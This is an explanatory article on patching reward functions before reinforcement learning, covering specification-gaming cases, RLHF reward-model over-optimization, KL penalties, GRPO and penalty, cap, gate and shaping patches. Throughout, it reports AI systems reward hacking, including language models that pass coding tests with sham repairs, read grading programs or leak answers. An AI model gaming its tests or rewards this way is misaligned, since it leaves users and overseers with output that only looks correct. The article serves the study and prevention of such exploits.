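# Patching reward functions against anticipated exploits before training

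## What a reward patch is and when it is applied

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward function almost never captures everything its designer wants, so a system can earn a high score through behavior that nobody intended. Designers often anticipate some of this behavior. For example, a simulated robot may score higher with a taller body, or a chatbot with a longer answer, so designers add a penalty, a normalization or a constraint to remove the advantage. Such a change to the reward, or to the rules around it, is called a patch.

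*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a patch that only partly worked. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures, with bodies made of blocks, that jump as high as possible. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copied and mutated the creatures with the best scores. The score was at first the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached during the test. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally the winner was a tall, static tower whose center of gravity was high from the start.

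For the next set of experiments, Krcah changed the score to how high the block that started nearest the ground got. A motionless tower earns nothing under this rule, because its lowest block stays on the floor. Some creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before, but Krcah saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks, a sort of head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot, the block that the score tracked, high into the air.

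The usual vocabulary fits this case, even though evolution did the training. The reward function is the scoring rule, which evolutionary researchers call a fitness function. A policy is generally a rule for choosing actions or writing answers, and here it is the behavior being trained. Krcah's true reward was jumping, which a person can recognize on video but the program did not measure. The program measured heights, which were proxy rewards because they stood in for jumping during training. Standing still as a tower and somersaulting are both exploits, since they score well on a proxy without doing what the designer wanted. Learning such exploits is called reward hacking.

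A proxy can be a sensible measure and still fail in this way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it ranks two behaviors differently from the true reward. Among short creatures that hop, a higher center of gravity does mean a better jump, so the two rankings agree. They differ only for the tower, a body that random variation would seldom produce but that selection on height favors. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot. Ordinarily a robot that cleans more uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

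Krcah's patch stopped the exploit it targeted, but tall bodies still had an advantage. Height had earned points by raising the center of gravity, and after the patch it earned points because a longer pole swings its foot higher. Lehman and colleagues warn against deciding in hindsight that an exploit should have been expected, since it is easy to predict once somebody has explained it. Their warning applies here even though Karl Sims's earlier creatures, bred for speed, had grown tall and toppled over.

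### When the patch goes in

Designers can patch a reward at three different times, and the evidence behind the patch differs with the time.

A designer writes a foreseen patch by reasoning alone, before any run has gone wrong. The standard example is the vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, so a designer who foresees this can add a penalty for knocking it over. But the room also contains other things the robot could disrupt, such as electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and penalize every possible disruption. Even a hazard that the designer lists may recur in another form. In one project with GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, researchers limited the processor time that a candidate repair could use, apparently as a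 precaution against runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program computes nothing.

A carried-over patch responds to an exploit from an earlier run and is in place when the next run starts. Krcah's change of score was one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases from researchers, describes another that worked better. A developer named Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokemon Red* and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent settled in a corner of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new so that the animations no longer triggered the reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

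A mid-run patch is applied during training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes a related automatic method in early software, which measured how far a model had moved from its starting point and adjusted the penalty on that movement as training went on. By the time a mid-run patch is applied, the policy may already have learned the exploit, and Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward is unlikely to stop using it.

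Both foreseen and carried-over patches count as pre-emptive here, because both are in force when a training run begins. The distinction from mid-run patching is not always clear, because some designers save time by starting a run from the network that the previous run produced. The policy may then have already learned the exploit, even though the patch is in place from the first step.

Carried-over patches are by far the better documented kind. In correspondence for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers described how they had arrived at the reward in eight publications on self-driving. All eight had used some version of the same procedure, in which the designers wrote down a weighted sum of terms, trained the system, looked at its driving, and adjusted the weights or terms until the result was satisfactory. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) treats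 this loop as the normal way to design a reward, and compares systems in which a language model does the proposing and revising. Extra rounds bring diminishing returns in those systems, probably because later revisions mostly retune the weights and seldom change the structure of the sum.

The imbalance in the record needs careful interpretation, because when a patch against an anticipated exploit works, there is no incident to report. Published papers would not necessarily mention the patch either. Only one of the ten driving papers at the center of the 2021 study thoroughly described its reward and the rest of its training problem. Collections of anecdotes favor surprises, and Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions. Their cases prove that patches can fail in particular ways, but nobody can compute a failure rate from them.

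### Rewards for language models

Much of the recent work on patches concerns language models, where the behavior is a written answer and the reward comes from either people's preferences or an automatic check.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers. The score is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, whether the answers serve the people who asked. The two differ where the reward model has learned to favor features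 that merely accompanied good answers in its data. Wang and colleagues give an authoritative tone and formatting as examples. Lambert writes that the score typically keeps climbing during such a run, while the quality of the answers, measured separately, rises for a time and then falls. In one experiment described in Lambert's book, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used to train the language model no longer carried over to the other.

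Patches in RLHF can also change what the judges see. Dharna and colleagues recount an early experiment with human feedback in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. The researchers patched this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without changing the reward's formula.

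The KL penalty is a more general safeguard. KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and in RLHF it compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. The quantity to be maximized is then

reward model's score − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model),

averaged over prompts and answers, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the software takes an answer that the current model has just written and subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the reference model from the logarithm of its probability under the current one. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the difference is about 2.3, and the charge for that answer is 2.3β. The penalty is therefore steep for text that the reference model would hardly ever have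 written, which is where a reward model has seen few examples and its scores are least trustworthy. But it is blind to the reason for a change. A better argument and a useless extra paragraph cost the same if they are equally improbable under the reference model. Lambert finds the penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that some recent training work leaves it out, and in such runs more depends on the reward itself.

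A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a check. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a marked box. A short piece of code then extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on inputs with known outputs. For example, a Fibonacci function must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Some designers give a reward only if every test passes, and others give partial credit.

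Researchers disagree about how well such checks resist exploitation. Lambert considers models in these domains robust to over-optimization, which is why most training setups there don't use a learned reward model. Wang and colleagues object that a check on the final answer ignores how the model got there, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation. The Fibonacci tests seem to support this objection, because a function that only returns the three expected outputs from storage would pass them all. The security of a verifiable reward therefore depends on what the check covers, and automating the check does not widen that coverage.

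Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training algorithm that works with either source of reward. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the algorithm scores them. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

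A patch that penalizes all the answers in a group equally has no effect, because only differences within the group count. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a very small penalty. If all four answers are correct and a length penalty lowers their rewards to 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the shortest answer gets an advantage of about 1.3, not much less than the single correct answer got in the first group. Lambert notes that prompts with little variation in reward get inflated advantages, and describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. Its drawback is that it gives less weight to hard problems on which only one or two answers succeed.

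Best-of-n selection involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward scores them, and the highest scorer is the output. The reward has no influence when n is 1, and a larger n means harder optimization against it. Lambert writes that the method stays much closer to the original model, measured by KL divergence, than reinforcement learning does. Using it to find out what a reward favors takes little compute. If the winner among 64 answers is regularly the longest, training on the same reward will probably lengthen answers too. The absence of a behavior among the winners is weaker evidence that training won't produce it, because selection can only pick from what the model already writes occasionally, whereas training can build up, over thousands of small steps, a behavior that the original model would never have shown.

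### What a designer needs to know about a patch

Wang and colleagues regard ad hoc patches as an insufficient answer to reward hacking. Whidden's raised threshold did work, but Krcah's new score led directly to another exploit. How often do patches work, and does it help if the designer has already seen the exploit in an earlier run? When a patch does close one exploit, what behavior does the optimization produce instead, and what behavior that the designer wanted to keep is lost?

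Krcah could not have detected the exploit from the score, because by that measure the somersaulting creatures were the best jumpers so far. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports the same problem with simulated humanoids, on tasks that came with a ready-made reward for walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of that reward, and human raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that hopped along facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies.

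## Finding the exploits before training starts

Designers can't patch a particular exploit until somebody has thought of it. The easiest way to get ideas is to read about what went wrong for other people. Calculations on paper take more effort. Letting a capable model attack the reward takes still more, but even that can be a small effort compared with a large training run.

### Catalogues of past exploits

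Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of reward hacking cases since 2018. It began with 30 examples, many of them from earlier lists, and anyone can submit another. Dharna and colleagues cover fewer cases in more depth. Of their 26 accounts, 16 are new and come from the researchers who saw the behavior. The rest come from interviews and publications.

Such a list is most useful when a designer looks for patterns in it. One pattern is a reward for something that grows back. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 test of teamwork between learning agents, the designers rewarded damage to enemy shields. Some shields regenerate, and the agents learned to let them recover and then shoot them down again. In a case public since 2016, a boat-racing agent had exploited reappearing targets in much the same way.

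These catalogues contain little about remedies, because a patch that works from the start leaves no incident to collect. Krakovna includes a case only if the system gamed its objective, and Dharna and colleagues looked for behavior that surprised the researchers. Any fix in the catalogues comes at the end of a story about a failure, as Whidden's higher threshold did.

Recent work on coding agents has catalogued exploits by deliberately searching for them, rather than by collecting ones that surprised researchers. A coding agent works in an environment, which consists of a task, a computer workspace and a program that grades the result. Researchers told models to cheat in these environments and kept recordings of the successful attempts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) presents 3,632 recordings from 323 environments. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026),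 in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report the same number of recordings but count 409 environments, or 22 percent of the 1,860 tasks in their audit. The collection is limited to exploits that those particular models managed to find.

### Checks on paper

A designer can find some exploits by calculating what unwanted behavior would earn. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* sets out eight checks for inspecting a reward function and applies them to published rewards for self-driving. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty. The other four are only warnings about outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and gaps in the written task description.

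The first check is for reward shaping, which means rewarding success and also behavior that tends to lead to it. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the center of its lane. A shaping reward can backfire when the behavior it encourages is wrong for the situation. One publication penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

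In the second check, the designer calculates the reward for two outcomes that anybody could rank. The researchers compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. In those seven, the reward for the first half of the trip or the penalty for standing still outweighed the penalty for crashing.

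The third check extends this to risk. Suppose a reward gives 100 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked (the numbers are invented). A policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes gets 100p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is one third. Driving therefore gets a higher average reward than parking even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was for a racing video game.

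The fourth check is for loopholes. The designer takes a trajectory that contains unwanted behavior, changes it as little as possible to remove that behavior, and calculates the total reward for both versions. If the unwanted version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. The researchers describe applying this check to behavior that a trained policy has already shown, but a designer can make the same comparison before training with an imagined trajectory.

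In an invented boat race, the course has 20 targets worth 10 points each and a 100-point bonus for crossing the finish line. A boat that hits every target and finishes in 60 seconds earns 300 points. A bay beside the start has three more 10-point targets, which reappear ten seconds after a boat hits them. A boat that circles in the bay earns 30 points every ten seconds, or 540 over the full 180 seconds of the race. Circling earns 240 points more than finishing, so the reward function has a loophole.

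Cutting the race to 90 seconds reduces the reward for circling the whole time to 270 points, less than the 300 for finishing. But a boat could still circle for the first 30 seconds, collect 90 points, and then complete the course for another 300. A designer who compared only circling with finishing would miss this mixture, because the check covers only the trajectories that somebody thinks to try.

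The real case behind this example is CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant racing well. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'. DeepMind (2020) classes the case as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

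The arithmetic that would have exposed this exploit is easy, but it's hard to know what to put into it. A designer would have needed to know that the targets reappear, how soon they do, and that three of them are close enough together for a boat to circle between them. The scoring rule contains none of this information, and the researchers had taken the rule from someone else's game.

### How designers choose rewards in practice

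All these calculations use the total reward over a whole trip. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that people with experience in reinforcement learning seldom think about rewards this way. They gave 30 participants, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a very small simulated world.

The world was a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again. The true reward was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers promised a bonus to those whose agents finished in the top ten.

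Booth and colleagues judged each submitted reward by calculating the best policy under it and comparing that policy's performance with that of the best policy under the obvious reward of 1 for every step without hunger. Of the 30 rewards, 53 percent failed for at least one placement of the food and water. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed, but only 47 percent passed when they were in opposite corners.

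One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and worse to be thirsty than hungry. The resulting reward was 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone and −0.35 for thirst alone. Although each number looks sensible, the best policy under this reward is to stay beside the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on every step, up to 60 in an episode. An agent that sets out for the food may become thirsty on the way and lose a point at every step until it gets back to the water.

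Most participants (83 percent) judged how good each state was in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. People who judge states this way would also miss the CoastRunners exploit, because hitting a target is harmless, and even desirable, unless the boat does nothing else.

Trial and error doesn't reliably make up for this. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Participants in the experiment tried about four rewards on average. Using three standard algorithms, the researchers tested the rewards of the 22 people who had tried several and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. One person had tried a reward that scored 138,092 over a full training run with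 one algorithm, but submitted another that scored 1,031.

An hour with one toy problem is a limited test, and designers with more time may do better. But the task was easy by the standards of the field, and any of the available algorithms could have learned it from the obvious reward. Where the environment is small enough, the researchers' method of checking a reward is worth copying. They solved for the best policy under the reward and looked at what it did. This can expose an exploit that nobody imagined, but it isn't feasible for a language model that writes software.

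### Attacking the reward with scripts and models

In larger environments, designers can still run a few policies that deserve no reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, recommend testing policies that give a constant answer, submit nothing or always report failure, and checking that each scores about zero. They trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments and had to fix this kind of flaw in 16 of them. One task was to write a graphics driver, and 93 percent of the visible tests of the driver's compiler passed only if compilation failed. The three best drivers by score got between 0.71 and 0.76, with about four fifths of that score coming from rejecting everything. The best honest driver got 0.37.

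One script can miss an exploit that another reveals. In a cryptography task, a program that always gave the same verdict earned nothing, but the researchers calculated that one that chose its verdict by coin flip would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. Such scripts take minutes to write, but they reveal only the exploits that need no skill. Designers have started to use language models to look for the rest.

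*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, reports how well such a search works when the researchers already know the exploits. They built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. In the easiest type, code passes if it contains a certain comment. In a harder one, the grading program calculates the right answers from data that the submitted code can alter. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each succeeded on about 35 percent of the unseen problems.

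This probably overestimates what a similar model would find in a designer's own environment, because every problem description hinted at its exploit. Fine-tuning on known exploits taught the models few new ones and mostly made them more consistent at finding those they could already find when asked. A designer who trains a model this way may therefore get a more reliable search for familiar kinds of flaw, but little improvement on unfamiliar ones.

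Stronger models find more exploits, so a low exploit rate may mean either that the tests are good or that the attacker is weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs in which a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. An attacking model wrote sham repairs, and Rajan ran those that passed alongside the correct repair to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing repair that behaved differently from the correct one on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 percent.

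Some of these differences may be harmless. Only 21.8 percent of the tasks had a repair from the stronger attacker that differed on an input the bug report described. When Rajan hid the correct repair from this attacker, 31 percent of its supposed exploits turned out to be the correct repair, so a designer who treated every success as an exploit would have patched the reward function against correct answers. Running the attacks and comparisons cost about $14 in model fees.

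An attacker cheats successfully much more often when it can read the grading program. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully in 23 percent of attempts without the program and 83 percent with it, and Claude Opus 5 went from 70 to 99 percent. Designers already have the grading program, so they can give their attacker this advantage, which the policy in training may never have.

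At least one developer now screens this way before a large run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes several rounds in which an agent searched the environments for hacks and the developers cleaned up what it found. They kept checking during training, in case the policy found shortcuts that the agent had missed, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of all attempts. That low rate can't be attributed to screening alone, because the developers also set the reward for every confirmed hack to zero. The figure also excludes undetected hacks.

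### What decides whether an exploit can be foreseen

An exploit is easiest to foresee when it is apparent from the reward formula, but many exploits also depend on the environment and the agent. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the CoastRunners agent would have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon. They also trace the *Pokemon Red* agent's fixation on animated scenery to the combination of a reward for novelty, an environment with moving water and flowers, and an agent that received raw pixels. An agent that knew only that flowers were present, and not their exact shape and color, would have gained nothing by watching them. But it might have found another endless source of novelty, which the designer would have had to foresee instead.

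How well a reward function works also depends on the learner. In one of Booth and colleagues' simulations, agents with the same four reward values spent many times more steps free of hunger when the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, was 0.8 rather than 0.99. Language models also differ in how readily they use exploits. The two models in EleutherAI's test found about the same share of exploits when told to look, but without that instruction GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Knowing that a model can find an exploit therefore isn't enough to predict whether training will produce it.

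In a second study, EleutherAI looked for early signs that a model was about to start exploiting. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and saved copies as training went on. Exploits were too rare in the earliest copies to count without drawing a great many samples, so the researchers used importance sampling. They took opening words from the reasoning of a second copy that already exploited, let the early copy continue from there, and weighted each successful exploit by how likely the early copy was to write those words compared with the second copy. If it was a thousand times less likely, the exploit counted as a thousandth of one.

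The estimates were far too low at first. For the first saved copy, the method gave about 3 exploits in a billion answers, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The trend across the first three copies was more useful, and correctly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models trained on other material, which made them easy to tell apart. The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning. The method needs a model that has already started training, so a designer can use it for warnings early in a run but not before one.

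The estimates were low for a reason that also makes exploits harder to find in advance. In one early copy, 35 of the 56 exploits the researchers examined came with reasoning that contained no word like "cheat" or "bypass". The model had apparently been trying to solve the problem and had written code that happened to pass. In a later copy, only 17 percent of exploits were like this. An attacker instructed to cheat starts out intending to, as the later copies did, and may never try the clumsy, honest-looking answers that first earn a reward through an exploit.

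Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before launch and still made 305 fixes across 114 of them during training. Many of the fixes addressed crashes and broken tasks, but 60 environments had leaked some form of the correct answer to the agents, often through error messages or feedback. The researchers call the policy "the most thorough auditor" because they first found many types of flaw by looking at its attempts rather than by reading the code.

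## Forms of patch and the incentive each one creates

A designer who knows about an exploit still has to choose a patch, and each form of patch creates an incentive for some new behavior. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its quality plus 0.01 for every token (a word or part of a word). The designer wants quality alone but can observe only the total score and the length. The model being trained can write three answers: A has quality 5 and 100 tokens, B has quality 4 and 300 tokens, and C has quality 2 and 10 tokens. Without a patch, the padded answer B gets the highest score.

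In the table, P is the unpatched score and n is the number of tokens. The text below explains the settings.

| Patch | Reward | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | 6 | 7 | 2.1 | B |
| Small penalty | P − 0.01n | 5 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Large penalty | P − 0.05n | 1 | −8 | 1.6 | C |
| Division by length | P / n | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.21 | C |
| Cap | the smaller of P and 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.1 | A and B |
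| Validity check | P if n ≤ 200, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0 | 2.1 | A |
| Potential-based shaping | P − 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.9 | B |
| Constraint on average length | P − 0.02(n − 150) | 7 | 4 | 4.9 | A |

### Subtracting a penalty

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of the exploited quantity, so the reward becomes P − cn, where c is the rate. At a rate of 0.01 the penalty cancels the bonus exactly, and the answers rank by quality. A ranks first at any rate between 0.005 and about 0.043, so the designer doesn't need to set the rate precisely. Below that range a longer, worse answer ranks first, and above it a shorter, worse one does.

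The range shrinks as more answers become available. Suppose the model can also write an answer D with quality 4.9 and 40 tokens. D scores higher than A once the rate passes about 0.012. Switching from A to D loses little quality, but the model tries far more than four answers during training, and a rate that is slightly too high rewards a long series of small cuts. The cuts stop only when removing another token would lower quality by more than it lowers the penalty.

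*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports this kind of tradeoff in a model that names emotions. Its metric gave higher scores to longer lists, because each extra word was another chance of a match and synonyms were not penalized. The researchers had seen the model pad its lists, so they tried three penalties of increasing strength, all of which stopped the padding. Performance fell from 68.39 without a penalty to 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60 with them, and the strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate.

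Several mild penalties can add up to a severe one. In *RLNVR* (2025), researchers penalized a language model separately for echoing text, repeating itself, lacking diversity, matching certain patterns and giving empty responses. Each penalty was between 0.1 and 0.3, while the positive reward was typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model learned to echo its prompt despite the penalty for echoing, because original text risked several penalties at once. The researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and advise keeping the combined maximum below half the typical reward. That rule has little support, since they report a combined maximum of 0.85 for both the failed system and the corrected one.

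Doing nothing is often the surest way to avoid a penalty. *RLVP* (2026) tested a penalty with no reward for completing the task, and task success fell to zero in every repetition. Its design rules are to penalize only what the agent does, not what it fails to do, and to pair each penalty with credit for the permitted alternative. The credit has no effect if the agent never tries that alternative, so the researchers also gave the agent demonstrations.

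### Dividing by the exploited quantity

Dividing by the token count changes the reward to P/n, the score per token. This removes the advantage of adding tokens that contribute less than the current average, but it also rewards removing any below-average token, even a useful one. Answer C wins easily in the example, and a one-token answer with quality 0.5 would score even higher, at 0.51.

Softening the division doesn't necessarily help. If the designer divides by the square root of the length, C still comes first, with 0.66 against 0.60 for A. A floor on the divisor works better here. Dividing by the length or by 100, whichever is larger, puts A first, but the divisor is constant below 100 tokens, so the original bonus for length returns there.

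Division also goes wrong when scores are negative, as a reward model's scores can be. An answer with a score of −3 gets −0.3 if it has 10 tokens and −0.01 if it has 300, so padding a bad answer raises its reward. Division is suitable when the designer wants a rate, such as distance per unit of fuel, and the agent can't make the divisor very small.

### Capping or bounding the reward

The simplest cap sets the reward to the smaller of P and a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 6, answers A and B tie, and with a ceiling of 6.5, B still wins. No ceiling puts A ahead of B, because a cap can't reverse the order of two scores. A cap therefore removes the incentive to push an exploit past the ceiling, but it doesn't make the intended behavior score higher than the exploit. It also removes the incentive for real improvements above the ceiling.

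Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several bounds on the reward when training Gemma2-2B, a small language model. Their reward model agreed with about 70 percent of held-out preferences, and another language model compared the trained policy's answers with those from before reinforcement learning. Without a patch, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. The final unpatched policy won only 0.1 percent of comparisons on a benchmark that corrects for length. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward mitigated the problem, as did a stronger KL penalty.

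The patch that Fu and colleagues recommend has a smooth ceiling. It subtracts a reference answer's score from the new answer's score and puts the difference, d, through the formula

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Increasing the difference from 0 to 2 raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88, but increasing it from 4 to 6 raises the reward only from 0.98 to just under 1. The incentive is strongest at the start of training, when the policy still writes answers much like the reference, and weakens at high scores, which the researchers found easier to exploit. This policy won 70.8 percent of comparisons on the same benchmark.

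When Fu and colleagues clipped each score to within one standard deviation of a running average, the policy won no comparisons. The running average probably rose as the policy exploited the reward, raising the upper bound with it. Rescaling each score between the lowest and highest seen so far did much better, with a win rate of 67.0 percent. That range also moves, but it can only widen, so further gains count for less.

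The unpatched policy is easy to beat because it trained with a very weak KL penalty. The smooth bound also did little to improve the best version of the model saved during a run. It mainly kept later versions from deteriorating, which gave a developer more time to stop. The benefit was small on Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse without the patch. It was also smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a critic, a network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge the differences that the bound has reduced.

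### Paying only if a check passes

A validity check, often called a gate, multiplies the reward by 1 if the behavior meets a condition and by 0 if it doesn't. For language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that test whether an answer follows a required format. In the example, the condition is a limit of 200 tokens, so B earns nothing and A wins.

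The incentive is to pass the check with as little change as possible and then collect whatever reward the proxy still offers. If the model pads answer A to 200 tokens without changing its quality, the score rises from 6 to 7. At 201 tokens it falls to zero. Because the drop is so sudden, the reward doesn't show the policy which direction to move in when all its answers fail, and under GRPO a group of answers that all earn zero provides no learning signal.

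Negative scores can also give the policy an incentive to fail the check on purpose. If an honest attempt earns −1 and an invalid one earns 0, the policy scores higher with the invalid one. The designer can prevent this by scoring invalid answers below the worst valid score.

A softer gate multiplies two measurements. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, first rewards small wheeled robots for the sum of their forward speed and their alignment with a commanded direction. A robot can earn that reward by doing only one of the two, so the tutorial replaces the sum with a product. The robots then learned faster, but they drove in reverse when the command pointed behind them. Their forward speed and alignment were both negative, so the product was positive. Setting negative factors to zero before multiplying would remove the reward for reversing.

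### Potential-based shaping

Some exploits come from reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. It was rewarded for part of each circle and not punished for the rest.

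Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1. Without a time limit or a discount on future rewards, an agent can collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

A smaller bonus isn't necessarily safer. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal gives the agent a large reward but commits it to a very long wait before it can earn more. If the designer adds a reward one-twentieth as large at a useful stopping point along the way, the policy with the highest average reward stays there.

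Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these exploits. The designer gives every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s), its potential. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's row, each position has a potential 3 higher than the one before it, and there is no discount. A step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses an extra 3, so a round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

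The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes five steps.

1. Suppose a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each reward counts γ times as much as it would have one step earlier, so the extra rewards add up to [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
2. The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. The same happens between each bracket and the next.
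3. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left.
4. The first of these terms is zero if the designer gives every final state a potential of zero. If the trip never ends, the term shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.
5. The extra rewards therefore total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy that starts from s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy before shaping is still the best.

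The fourth step is easy to overlook. If a run reaches its time limit in a high-potential state and the designer doesn't subtract that potential, policies that end there keep an advantage.

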